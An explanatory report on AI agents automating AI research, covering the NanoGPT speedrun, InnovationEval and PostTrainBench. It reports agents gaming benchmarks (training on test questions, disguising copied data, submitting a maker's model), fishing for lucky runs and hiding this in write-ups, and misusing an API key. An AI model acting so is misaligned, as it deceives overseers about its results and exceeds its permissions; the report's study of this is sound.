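According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the user typically provides the scoring program, so a person still decides what counts as better. The loop resembles the Darwin Gödel Machine's, but it modifies whatever program the user chooses instead of the agent's own scaffold.

One such program was a kernel, a small routine that does one heavily used calculation on the chips. This kernel did a large matrix multiplication in Gemini by dividing it into smaller ones. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide it, which made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

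The overall saving is so much smaller because the kernel takes up only a small part of training time. Google DeepMind doesn't give that share, but its two percentages imply that it was about 5%. If training takes 100 days and the kernel accounts for 5.3 of them, making the kernel 1.23 times as fast cuts its time to 4.3 days and the total to 99. Even a kernel that took no time would have saved only about 5%. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and it applies to any improvement in one part of a long process.

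Training a large model is so expensive that even a 1% time saving is worthwhile. AlphaEvolve also cut kernel optimization from weeks of expert work to days of automated experiments. Gemini models proposed the new kernel, so a model sped up the training of its own successors. But the new kernel does the same multiplication as the old one, so the next Gemini will be no more capable unless Google uses the saved time for more training. By the 6 × N × D formula, that time would be enough to train on about 1% more text.

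AlphaEvolve made deeper changes to a training recipe that uses gradient descent to search for faster ways to multiply matrices. It started from a skeleton program and changed the optimizer, the starting weights and the loss over 15 rounds of edits. The resulting program found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needs.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

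An agent that tries hundreds of changes to a language model's recipe needs training runs that are short and cheap. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in May 2024, has become the usual choice. Contestants compete to train a small language model on web text in the least time, using eight H100 chips. A run ends when the model's loss on text held back from training falls to 3.28, which is equivalent to guessing evenly among about 27 tokens. The network starts from the smallest GPT-2 design, with 124 million weights, but contestants may change the design, the optimizer, the settings and the low-level code.

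The speedrun trains models far weaker than the agents that now compete in it, so it doesn't itself produce a successor that surpasses its maker. It matters to self-improvement only if the tricks contestants find also work on large models. Muon, an optimizer that people invented for the speedrun and used to set its third record, is the best evidence that they can.

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. In plain gradient descent, the rule is simply to multiply each gradient by the learning rate. The gradient for a weight matrix is itself a matrix, which mathematicians can break down into separate patterns of change, each with its own strength. A few strong patterns usually dominate, so plain gradient descent learns those quickly and the others slowly. Muon makes the strengths roughly equal. In one common version, it first scales the matrix so that no strength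 s is above 1, then applies this formula five times:

s → 3.4445s − 4.775s³ + 2.0315s⁵

The calculation changes a pattern's strength from 0.9 to about 0.68 and another's from 0.05 to about 0.76, so two patterns that differed by a factor of 18 end up nearly equal. Muon can apply the formula to the whole matrix using only matrix multiplication, which AI chips do very fast, so it doesn't have to work out the patterns one by one.

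METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes that the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models, adopted Muon. Kimi K2 has about a trillion weights, roughly 8,000 times as many as the speedrun's model.

Not every change carries over so well between training setups. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, tried a variant of Muon on nanochat, Karpathy's small project for training a chatbot. Similar changes had mostly helped in other setups, but nanochat already used Muon, and the variant made its results worse.

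In April 2026, METR sorted the speedrun's first 77 records by where each idea came from. Across those records, 36 contributors had cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Ideas imported directly from papers and software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adaptations of existing work added a factor of 3.0, and new inventions added a factor of 1.6. Most of the 31-fold speedup therefore came from applying already published work. One record made training 30% faster mainly by switching to a newly released tool for attention. Inventions became more common once contestants had used up the easy imports. Muon was the only invention in the first 20 records, but inventions made up a third of the later ones.

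Four of the 77 records credited an AI agent alongside a person. METR rated all four shallow or moderate in depth, though they didn't look very different from other recent records. One agent, Station, noticed that the compiled code was ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. It is hard to conclude much from four successes without knowing how closely people guided the agents or how many attempts failed.

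### Autoresearch and the 153 runs

Karpathy published autoresearch in March 2026 as a minimal program for experiments that run without supervision. A person writes instructions in a text file. An agent then edits a single training file, trains a small model for five minutes and checks its loss on held-back text. It keeps the change if the loss improved, discards it otherwise, and tries another. Every run has the same time limit, which makes the results easy to compare, but a change that helps only in longer training will look useless. METR reports that autoresearch found speedups for nanochat.

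The AI company Prime Intellect ran a similar loop at a much larger scale, using a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of seconds. This version lets contestants change only the optimizer, the schedules, the starting weights and some settings. According to the company's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026), two agents carried out about 10,000 training runs in two weeks. Claude Opus 4.7 reached the target loss in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human recipe.

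Those agents struggled to come up with new ideas, perhaps because they focused too much on earlier contestants' submissions. Prime Intellect cut off internet access for the next experiment. Its *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, covers 153 runs by 18 models. Each agent had eight H200 chips, a training script with ordinary tuned settings and a file of rules. It was told that a better method existed, but not what it was.

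The starting script needed 3,290 steps, and the best human result had by then improved to 2,600. Prime Intellect measured how much of the difference each agent made up:

gap closed = (3,290 − agent's steps) / (3,290 − 2,600)

Anthropic's Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps, closing 81.7% of the gap (564 of 690 steps). The table gives some of the results in Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* as of August 2026, when a few of the other models were still running.

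| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Gap closed (%) | Length of run (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7 | 8.7 |
| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6 | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52.2 | 3.6 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39.4 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8.1 | 1.1 |

Fable 5's score is impressive but easy to misread. In absolute terms, its recipe needed 17% fewer steps than the starting script, compared with 21% fewer for the human record. Counting steps also favours optimizers that take fewer but slower steps. The human figure came from a submission that the contest had not yet accepted, so the gap could change.

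The comparison between models is rough too. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising, so the table shows the best runs rather than typical ones. After a day, two runs of the same model differed by about 54 steps, more than the 35 steps between Fable 5 and Opus 5. Fable 5's final lead of 194 steps is much larger than this noise, but its run was also three times as long as Opus 5's.

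Luck is unlikely to explain the records themselves. To claim one, an agent had to run its recipe eight times from fixed random starting points that it couldn't choose, and achieve an average loss below 3.27859 instead of 3.28. A recipe that only just met the 3.28 target would pass by chance about once in a thousand tries. Prime Intellect had tightened the rules because agents in earlier experiments repeated runs until they got favourable statistics.

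Most of the models found similar ideas, but the better ones tested them more carefully. Weaker models gave up on an idea after one bad run or mistook their own bugs for evidence against it. Grok 4.5 twice dropped a useful technique this way. Stronger models repeated borderline tests and retried failed ideas after the rest of the recipe had changed. Opus 5 set a new record by retuning a setting it had already tried, and Kimi K3 removed two features that had stopped helping. Late in its run, Fable 5 began testing pairs of changes that hurt results individually but helped together.

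In many of the better runs, the agent also made its own measurements of the noise. Prime Intellect had deliberately not mentioned one source of noise, which the agent discovered in 42 runs. Because of small differences in how the chips calculate, the same recipe gives slightly different losses even from the same starting point. This effect is much smaller than the difference between starting points, so an agent that tests two recipes from the same starting point can detect smaller improvements with the same amount of compute.

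Wang and colleagues tested how much records of past experiments help in choosing the next one. They asked language models to predict which recipe changes would work and measured the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings, where 1 is a perfect match. Across five training and inference setups, Opus 5 averaged 0.51 without records and 0.77 with records from the same setup. Of 13 models tested on one setup, the weakest with records predicted better than the strongest without them. Records also helped in an autoresearch loop limited to 24 experiments. Those from the same setup raised the best improvement found by 15.8%, and those from other setups raised it by 11.6%, so an agent can learn something about recipes in general.

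None of Prime Intellect's runs produced a fundamentally new method. The winning techniques, such as limiting the size of weight changes and averaging the weights near the end of training, were all close to published ones. Still, agents have improved quickly. In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, the leading models of 2025 struggled to reproduce known speedrun improvements even with detailed hints.

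### Starting from the record

Prime Intellect's agents started from a recipe that people had already greatly improved on, so there were known gains to rediscover. The agents in METR (2026) started closer to the best human result. In July, METR published runs by six models on the original, timed speedrun, starting from the 78th record of 85.56 seconds. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of chips.

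After METR re-tested the results, Opus 4.8's final recipe was about 1.5% faster than the starting one and GPT-5.5's about 1% faster. The apparent progress of the older GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 during their runs was all noise. In Prime Intellect's experiment, Opus 4.8 had reduced the number of steps by 8%. The two contests measure different things, but the contrast suggests that agents find it much easier to catch up than to go further. Prime Intellect describes a similar result from another test, NanoGPT-Bench, in which agents working for 2.7 days recovered less than a tenth of the progress humans had made in five months.

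METR also estimated when an agent is better value than a person. Based on interviews with two leading contributors and estimates for other records, it concluded that people need about 16 hours, or $2,500 of labour, to make training 1% faster. It defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and people achieve the same speedup. Opus 4.8's horizon was about $3,300, which bought a speedup of roughly 1.3%. With a larger budget, people would be better value.

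These amounts depend heavily on how much a speedup is estimated to cost in human labour. If a 1% speedup costs only $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon drops to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. But a different estimate wouldn't change how much faster the agent's recipe was. METR tested agents working alone, and a person working with an agent might do better than either would alone.

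The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the two best agents' changes and judged that about 70% of the ideas were good enough to accept. Those ideas accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's, because some of the gains came from brittle tricks. Opus 4.8 let training run past the end of its schedule and stopped it as soon as the loss reached the target. GPT-5.5 stopped updating part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target. These tricks save time in reaching a loss of exactly 3.28 but are of little use otherwise. METR considers them a form of reward hacking, although the maintainer thought some of the underlying techniques were reasonable.

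The maintainer's favourite change was GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that feeds text to the chips. GPT-5.5 found this improvement by measuring how long each part of a training step took. Most of the other changes adjusted settings and were less likely to help with other models.

Newer models may be more inventive. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a LessWrong post, describes a contest to train an image classifier quickly. The post found that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 gained mostly by shortening the training schedule, while Fable introduced new ideas into the recipe. METR's experiment didn't include Fable, so its results may underestimate what agents can now do at the limit of human progress.

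### A method that people invented

Speedrun agents receive a working recipe and a precise target, which makes careful tuning a good strategy. The research organization Epoch AI wanted to know whether an agent could invent a training method worth publishing. It chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method by human researchers, as the standard to match.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) introduces SDPO, a method designed to get more information out of failed attempts. In GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, a model attempts the same problem several times and earns a reward for each attempt, often 1 for success and 0 for failure. Every token in an attempt gets the same credit, which is the attempt's reward minus the group's average. If one of four attempts succeeds, the average is 0.25, so each token of the successful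 attempt gets 0.75 and each token of a failed one gets −0.25, even if only one token was wrong. If all four attempts fail, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

A program that fails usually produces an error message or a list of failed tests, which GRPO ignores. SDPO uses it as follows:

1. The model writes several attempts at a problem. In this role it is the student.
2. A computer runs each attempt and returns feedback, such as an error message. If another attempt solved the problem, that solution can serve as feedback too.
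3. The same model now reads the problem together with the feedback. In this role it is the teacher. It doesn't write a new answer, but goes through the original attempt and calculates how probable each token would be now that it has seen the feedback.
4. Gradient descent moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at every token, treating the teacher's probabilities as fixed.
5. The updated model makes new attempts, and the process repeats.

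In one of Hübotter and colleagues' examples, the model Qwen3-8B had to write a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. It wrote `list(range(1, n + 1))` and received feedback not to include n. Python's range stops just before its second number, so the mistake is the `+ 1`. The teacher's predictions differed from the student's at only a few tokens. The table uses made-up probabilities to show the calculation right after `n`, where the student could add 1 or close the bracket.

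| Next token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | SDPO's credit, log(teacher ÷ student) |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | 0.90 | 0.05 | −2.9 |
| ) | 0.10 | 0.95 | +2.3 |

The student therefore becomes less likely to write the plus sign and more likely to close the bracket. Where the student and teacher agree, the credit is zero, so training leaves the correct parts of the answer almost unchanged. The loss measures how far the student's and teacher's probabilities differ at each token, summed over all the tokens.

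The feedback has much the same role as STaR's hints, but STaR kept or discarded whole pieces of reasoning, whereas SDPO corrects individual tokens.

On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of competitive programming problems, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO. It matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. Larger models gained more, probably because they are better at working out from feedback what went wrong. On science and tool-use tasks without error messages, SDPO used only successful attempts as feedback and averaged 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for GRPO.

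SDPO doesn't outperform GRPO on every task. On biology questions, Qwen3-8B scored 59.9% after five hours of training with GRPO and 56.8% with SDPO. *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* (2026) has since combined the two methods, using GRPO for successful attempts and SDPO for failed ones.

### What the agents invented instead

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test from Epoch AI. Owen and Bye asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 to develop a new post-training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. The agents had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments, interpret the results and decide when to stop. Owen and Bye compared each agent's improvement over the existing method with that of SDPO, a published method whose paper neither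 model had seen in training. If the existing method scored 40 and SDPO scored 50, for example, an agent whose method scored 41.5 would have achieved 15% of SDPO's gain.

The best result was a 15% improvement, from GPT-5.6 Sol. Its method achieved 35% on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% once Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and excluded gains made outside the task's rules. Even this improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

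Both agents reported scores that overstated how well their methods worked. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from whichever happened to score well. If a method's scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of about one point, the best of ten runs can be expected to score about 1.5 points above the method's average, so even a useless method can look good. The agents' working notes show that they knew this. Fable 5 described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model with higher scores). In its write-up, Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only briefly and for only some of the measurements, and Sol didn't mention them at all in its own.

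The write-ups also described the new methods at length, although the methods had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye are unsure whether the agents were cheating deliberately, confused or inconsistent. Whatever the reason, a person has to check every result, which uses up much of the time that automation was supposed to save. Prime Intellect's agents could overclaim far less because a fixed program decided whether each record counted. It is much harder to write a program that judges whether a method is new or an explanation is honest.

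Besides struggling to come up with new ideas, the models had trouble making a known one work. By the time Owen and Bye finished their report, newer models had come out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by rebuilding part of SDPO. Its account didn't mention SDPO, though the model had searched the starting code for the name. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO but gave up after several bad results. Owen and Bye also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original. Hübotter and colleagues had also needed practical fixes, such as updating the teacher more slowly than the student to keep training stable.

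### How far one method can be a yardstick

The test compares agents with a single human success, SDPO, and leaves out the human projects that failed. A capable researcher with the same 3,000 hours of chip time might not have matched SDPO either, but Owen and Bye didn't test this. An agent might also do badly on this problem and well on another, such as network design or the choice of training data. Results from a few attempts also need caution because runs of the same model differed widely in Prime Intellect's experiment.

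The test also becomes less useful over time. Once a method is public, later models learn about it in training, so a good score may reflect memory instead of invention. This had already happened with GPT-6 Astra. Owen and Bye plan to repeat the test with more methods, which would help with both problems. Another approach is to give agents the research questions from papers that are not yet public and ask the papers' authors to grade the results.

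These limits affect the test's precision as a measure of invention more than its main findings. The 15% figure could easily be different for another method, but the agents' misleading reports and their failure to reproduce SDPO from its own paper don't depend on how hard SDPO was to invent. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* reports that in November 2026 five models all fell short of the target on a broader test of 25 machine-learning research problems. The models had 12 hours and access to H100 chips, and they had to design their own experiments and choose their own measures of success, which the speedrun had always supplied.

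## PostTrainBench and agents that fine-tune small models

PostTrainBench gives an agent a base model, one H100 chip and ten hours to fine-tune the model to do well on a particular test. Unlike the speedrun, it provides no recipe to start from, and it scores the finished model instead of the speed of training. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes the task and its first results.

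### The task and the score

The four base models are Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B and Google's Gemma-3-4B. The number before the "B" is roughly the model's size in billions of weights. PostTrainBench pairs each model with seven benchmarks, for a total of 28 tasks. The agent gets internet access and a script that scores a model on the benchmark, but no starter code, training data or settings. It decides everything else without further human input.

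The agent must not train on the benchmark's test questions or answers, change the scoring script, or fine-tune any model other than the one it received. The last rule matters because the models' makers offer their own finished versions as free downloads. After each run, another AI agent checks the code for violations. If it finds one, the run gets the score the model had before fine-tuning.

The final score is a weighted average over the benchmarks:

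| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Solve competition maths problems | 0.2265 |
| GPQA | Answer graduate-level science questions | 0.2246 |
| HealthBench-Easy | Give health advice in a conversation | 0.1841 |
| HumanEval | Write short Python functions | 0.1061 |
| GSM8K | Solve school maths word problems | 0.0936 |
| ArenaHard-Writing | Write creatively | 0.0904 |
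| BFCL | Call a software function correctly | 0.0746 |

Each benchmark's weight in the final score is inversely proportional to the gap between the scores of the makers' versions and the base models, averaged over the four models. The makers' versions lead by 27.5 points on AIME and 83.5 on BFCL, so a point on AIME counts about three times as much as a point on BFCL. Closing the whole gap on any one benchmark therefore adds about 6.2 points to the final score.

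### A run by Claude Opus 4.5

Rank and colleagues published a condensed log of Claude Opus 4.5 training Gemma-3-4B for HumanEval. The agent listed seven tasks, checked the clock and tested the base model on 20 problems, but the model solved none of them. The agent then searched the web for a public set of programming exercises and wrote a training script. The script used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. It also removed any exercise containing one of more than 70 telltale phrases from HumanEval.

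For its first training run, Opus 4.5 planned two passes through 203,178 examples. After five hours and 43 minutes, the run was only 38% complete, and then the command timed out. The full run would have taken nearly 15 hours, which Opus 4.5 could have estimated by timing the first few minutes.

With just under four hours left, Opus 4.5 cut the data to 20,000 examples, made a single pass and processed eight examples at a time instead of four. This run finished, with about a twentieth of the training originally planned. The trained model then failed to load because a configuration file was missing. The agent worked out that Gemma 3 needs this file because the model also handles images, and downloaded it from the original model's page. Once loaded, the trained model solved 28.7% of 150 problems. A last training run, with two passes through up to 30,000 examples, raised this to 37.3%, or 56 problems.

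The whole run took nine hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in Opus 4.5 fees. The failed training run took up more than half of that time. The agent recovered well, but it did nothing inventive, and an engineer who had fine-tuned a model before would probably have avoided the mistake. The improvement was still real, since the untrained Gemma scored only 0.5% on HumanEval even when Rank and colleagues put solved examples before the questions.

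### Results in March 2026

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best overall score, 23.2%. The table compares the models it fine-tuned with the base models, the base models given a few examples before each question, and the makers' own versions. All figures are percentages averaged over the four models.

| Benchmark | Base | Base, shown examples | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Makers' versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
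| AIME 2025 | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| GPQA | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| HealthBench-Easy | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| HumanEval | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| GSM8K | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| ArenaHard-Writing | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| BFCL | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

The base models score low partly because they answer in the wrong format. On GPQA, they score well below the 25% expected from guessing. Adding a few examples to the prompt raises their overall score from 7.5% to 18.1% without any training, so 18.1% is the better baseline for judging the agents.

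By that standard they achieved little outside function calling. BFCL alone contributes about 5.5 points to the lead of Opus 4.6's models over the base models with examples, more than the overall lead of 5.1 points. On the other six benchmarks together, Opus 4.6's models did slightly worse than the base models with examples. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the examples replaced the fixed conversation format that the trained models had to use. But Rank and colleagues expected an agent to reach around 30% fairly easily just by teaching a model to follow instructions and format its answers properly.

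The top scores were close. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 21.6% and GPT-5.2 scored 21.4%, while repeated runs of the same agent varied by 1 to 2.5 points. The improvement over time is clearer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9%, and Opus 4.5, released two months later, scored 17.1%. Scores also depended on the scaffold. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's own scaffold and 7.7% in an open-source one. Many agents stopped well before the ten-hour limit.

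Scores have risen since. In the version of *PostTrainBench* for the International Conference on Machine Learning, the best agent scores 27.9%, and the makers' versions still score 51.1%. A third-party table of 13 November 2026 lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 43.8% on version 1.2 of the benchmark. Scores on version 1.2 aren't comparable with those on version 1, including the 51.1% baseline.

### Why function calling was easy and competition maths was not

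GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on BFCL, while Google's version scored 67%. An agent also trained SmolLM3-3B to score 91%, compared with 84% for Hugging Face's version, even though Hugging Face had specifically trained its version to use tools.

Each BFCL question in this test gives a request and a description of one function. If the request is for the temperature in Oslo in Celsius, and the function is `get_weather(city, unit)`, the model has to write `get_weather("Oslo", "celsius")`. A base model can already understand the request, but it hasn't been trained to reply with only a function call. Public datasets contain many examples of such calls, so an agent can train the model to write them in a few hours. The agent could spend all ten hours on this one skill, while Google also had to train its version to chat, write and reason well.

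An AIME problem requires a long chain of reasoning, and one mistake usually makes the answer wrong. Copying the layout of good solutions doesn't help much. The test has only 30 problems, so an average of 5.0% means a typical model solved one or two.

The agents' methods didn't suit the problem either. Nearly all of them fine-tuned on example answers and then adjusted the data and settings. Only Claude models tried GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. Sonnet 4.6 used it on a third of its tasks and Opus 4.6 on 3%. GRPO can't learn from problems that the model being trained always fails, so an agent would need to start with easier ones and have time to work up to AIME.

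### AutoTrainess

Much of what goes wrong in these runs is routine. An agent may join training examples together incorrectly or use the wrong chat template, which is the set of markers that separates a user's messages from the model's. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *AutoTrainess*, tested whether written procedures could prevent such mistakes. Their system leaves the agent's model unchanged and gives it instructions and scripts for four jobs:

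1. For data, the agent looks at how the benchmark asks its questions before it settles on a format. It then checks the examples for errors, duplicates and leaked test questions.
2. For training, it uses one standard program and does a small trial before a full run.
3. For evaluation, it runs the official script, reads 15 random answers and decides whether the main fault lies in the data, the training or the answer format.
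4. For logging and planning, it records each experiment and sets a goal for the next one, with a definition of success.

These procedures raised GPT-5.4's score in OpenAI's scaffold from 23.2% to 26.9%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 12.1% to 19.6%. DeepSeek's gain is more convincing. Rank and colleagues found that GPT-5.4's overall score varied by about 2.4 points between runs, so luck could account for a good part of its 3.7-point rise.

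Yu and colleagues also removed one part at a time and had GPT-5.4 train Qwen3-4B again.

| Version | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| All four parts | 32.6 |
| Without data procedures | 29.1 |
| Without logging and planning | 24.1 |
| Without evaluation procedures | 24.0 |
| Without training procedures | 20.2 |
| Plain agent | 26.7 |

Three of the incomplete versions did worse than the plain agent, perhaps because the parts depend on one another or because some of these runs were unlucky. The log's effect is clearer from the errors. Without the log, the share of evaluation commands that failed rose from 7.6% to 19.6%, because the agent lost track of which saved model to test and which fixes it had already found.

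In tests by other groups, AutoTrainess did not always help. In *RSI-Master*, Du, Yang and colleagues (2026) used Kimi K3 to run several systems on Qwen3-4B. AutoTrainess averaged 30.8% over the seven benchmarks, far below plain Claude Code's 43.7%. These are unweighted averages under different test settings, so they aren't comparable to the official scores. AutoTrainess probably scored lower because a fixed procedure helps a weaker agent avoid mistakes but hinders a stronger one. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) came to the same view in *Athanor* while building their own training system. Earlier versions required a form for every recipe and an approval for every experiment, which held strong agents back more than it helped them.

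In RSI-Master, some agents each pursue one line of research, while others review the evidence from several lines and recommend what to try next. It averaged 54.5% in the same comparison, against 46.5% for the best rival agent system and 66.5% for Alibaba's own version of the model.

### How often the agents cheated

Reward hacking was common enough to affect the results. In their later tests, Rank and colleagues counted 23 violations involving training data across five agents. Opus 4.6 accounted for 12 of them in 84 runs, or one run in seven, and eight of those 12 were on HumanEval.

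The most common way agents cheated was to download the benchmark's test questions and train on them. Some agents copied test questions into a file of supposedly invented examples, and in one case Opus 4.6 also renamed the functions, which made the copying harder to spot. Others studied the questions their model had failed and wrote training examples to match. Kimi K2.5 once gave up on fine-tuning and submitted Alibaba's finished model as its own work.

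Some violations may have been mistakes. The public copy of BFCL has a section labelled "train" that contains the test questions, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained on it in runs with three of the four base models. The same agent produced the 89% result, which must come from a run that passed the check, since a flagged run gets the base model's score. However, the check can miss violations.

In another case, an agent broke a rule it had followed earlier in the same run. The agents had an API key for OpenAI's models, which the instructions allowed them to use only for scoring answers. About two and a half hours into the run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted this rule and looked for other data. Around the seventh hour, after several failed attempts, it used the key to generate training examples. Rank and colleagues think the rule was by then no longer in the text available to the model.

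PostTrainBench also suggests that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat, since the highest-scoring agent had the most violations. Its data support this only weakly, because Gemini 3.1 Pro came second and had no violations.

Restricting what agents can do seems to help prevent hacking. In RSI-Master, agents can only act through a fixed set of operations, and those that train models see overall scores but not the protected test questions. Du and colleagues recorded a hacking rate of 0.0%. The agent in AutoTrainess, by contrast, reads test questions with their right answers, diagnoses the failures and writes new training data to address them. It checks that data for leaks, but Rank and colleagues count training on examples written to match particular test failures as contamination.

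### One model for every test

An agent in PostTrainBench trains a separate model for each benchmark. This rewards narrow fitting, because a model can get a perfect score on function calling even if it can no longer hold a conversation. Rank and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that beating Google on BFCL, a function-calling benchmark, doesn't mean an agent could produce a good general assistant. Epoch AI takes the score as a sign of broad competence in post-training, since it covers four models and seven benchmarks. That is a fair description of the agent, which has to handle all 28 combinations, but each model it produces only needs to do well on one benchmark.

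*LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much harder it is for agents to train one model for several benchmarks than for a single benchmark. Agents had 20 hours on one chip to train a model for six benchmarks at once. The paper's single-benchmark runs, which lasted ten hours each, included three of the six. The table compares Qwen3-4B's average score on those three (GSM8K, GPQA and HumanEval), with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent's model.

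| System | A separate model for each benchmark (%) | One model for all six (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 59.6 | 47.3 |
| AutoTrainess | 57.0 | 42.1 |
| SRO | 66.8 | 66.1 |
| Alibaba's own version | – | 71.9 |

The plain agent lost 12 points when it had to train one model to do everything, while SRO, Liu and colleagues' own system, lost almost nothing. In SRO, a language model lists possible datasets, processing methods, mixing proportions and training settings, then suggests combinations of them. A statistical model trained on earlier results picks which combination to try next. This lets the system keep a good choice for one subject while changing the choice for another.

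The plain agent did even worse when it ran on GPT-5.4. Its general version of Qwen3-4B averaged 17.6% across the three subject areas, slightly below the untrained model's 18.1%. No system in this comparison got Qwen3-4B above 3.3% on AIME, where Alibaba's version scores 53.3%.

Zhou and colleagues gave agents about 300 times as much compute as PostTrainBench allows, plus starter code, which PostTrainBench agents don't get. Four copies of Claude Opus 5.5, each with eight chips, spent 104 hours and about 3,100 chip-hours turning Qwen3-4B's base model into a single general-purpose model. The agents could see their scores on six tests. Zhou and colleagues hid six other tests, which covered the same skills with different questions.

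| Version of Qwen3-4B | Known tests (%) | Hidden tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 15.9 | 9.2 |
| Trained by the agents | 67.3 | 48.2 |
| Alibaba's instruction-following version | 66.5 | 47.9 |
| Alibaba's reasoning version | 80.5 | 63.0 |

The agents' model and Alibaba's instruction-following version are effectively tied, since the differences are well within the margin of error. The tie on the hidden tests matters more, because the agents couldn't have fitted their model to questions they didn't know existed.

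They achieved this with known methods. Fine-tuning on public examples of reasoning brought the score on the known tests to 49.7%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 61.7%. The agents then averaged the weights of several of their models, which gave 65.5%, and fine-tuned on the merged model's shortest correct answers. One agent also solved a less familiar problem. Its model got stuck repeating itself when it always chose the most probable next token, as most of the tests required. Reinforcement learning didn't correct this, because during training the model picked tokens partly at random and rarely got stuck. The agent made the model always choose the most probable token in a quarter of its training attempts, and rebuilt the set of training problems. The next model's score rose from 49.7% to 57.3%.

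Competition maths improved too, from 8.9% to 38.4% on the known problems and from 4.3% to 33.3% on the hidden ones. So the failure on AIME in the ten-hour runs wasn't a fixed limit on what agents can do, although these agents were also newer. Alibaba's instruction-following version still scored higher on both sets, at 44.2% and 42.5%.

The tie also depends on one test, a text game in which models carry out household tasks step by step. The agents' model did especially well on that test, but without it trailed Alibaba's version by about four points in the measurements the agents worked with. The agents could not call a stronger model, but they had indirect help because stronger models had written much of the public data they used for training. All four agents chose the same main dataset within an hour, and they rarely checked whether its answers were correct.

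The project cost about $11,800, nine-tenths of it for chips. Around $8,000 of this went on the last six points.

### Students that can't replace their trainers

The trained models in these experiments are far weaker than the agents that trained them. Opus 4.5 planned an experiment, wrote the code and fixed it when it broke, while the Gemma model it produced failed 94 of 150 short programming exercises. Models this weak could not take over training the next model.

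Even much larger models have struggled with it. Three of the agents that Rank and colleagues tested, GLM 4.7, Qwen3 Max and Kimi K2 Thinking, produced models no better on average than the untrained ones. Yu and colleagues tried Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has about nine times as many weights as Qwen3-4B, as the agent in AutoTrainess and got poor results.

Du and colleagues have since had agents train the base version of the same model. The resulting model scored 41.2% on a set of recent programming problems, compared with 37.4% for Alibaba's finished version. That is impressive for automated training, but Yu and colleagues had found models like the finished version too weak to train others.

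## Models trained from scratch by AI agents

The agents in PostTrainBench started with models that companies had pre-trained. An agent that trains a model from scratch has to choose the network's size and design, find text to train on, write the training program and make it run fast. Its mistakes are also harder to correct, because pre-training uses most of the computing budget and rarely leaves time for a second attempt.

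AI agents did most of the work of training models from scratch in two cases from late 2026. In PreTrainBench, agents worked alone for a day and produced small models. At the company Mirendil, one researcher directed agents for three and a half months, and they produced a coding model with 100 to 500 billion weights.

### A day on 16 chips

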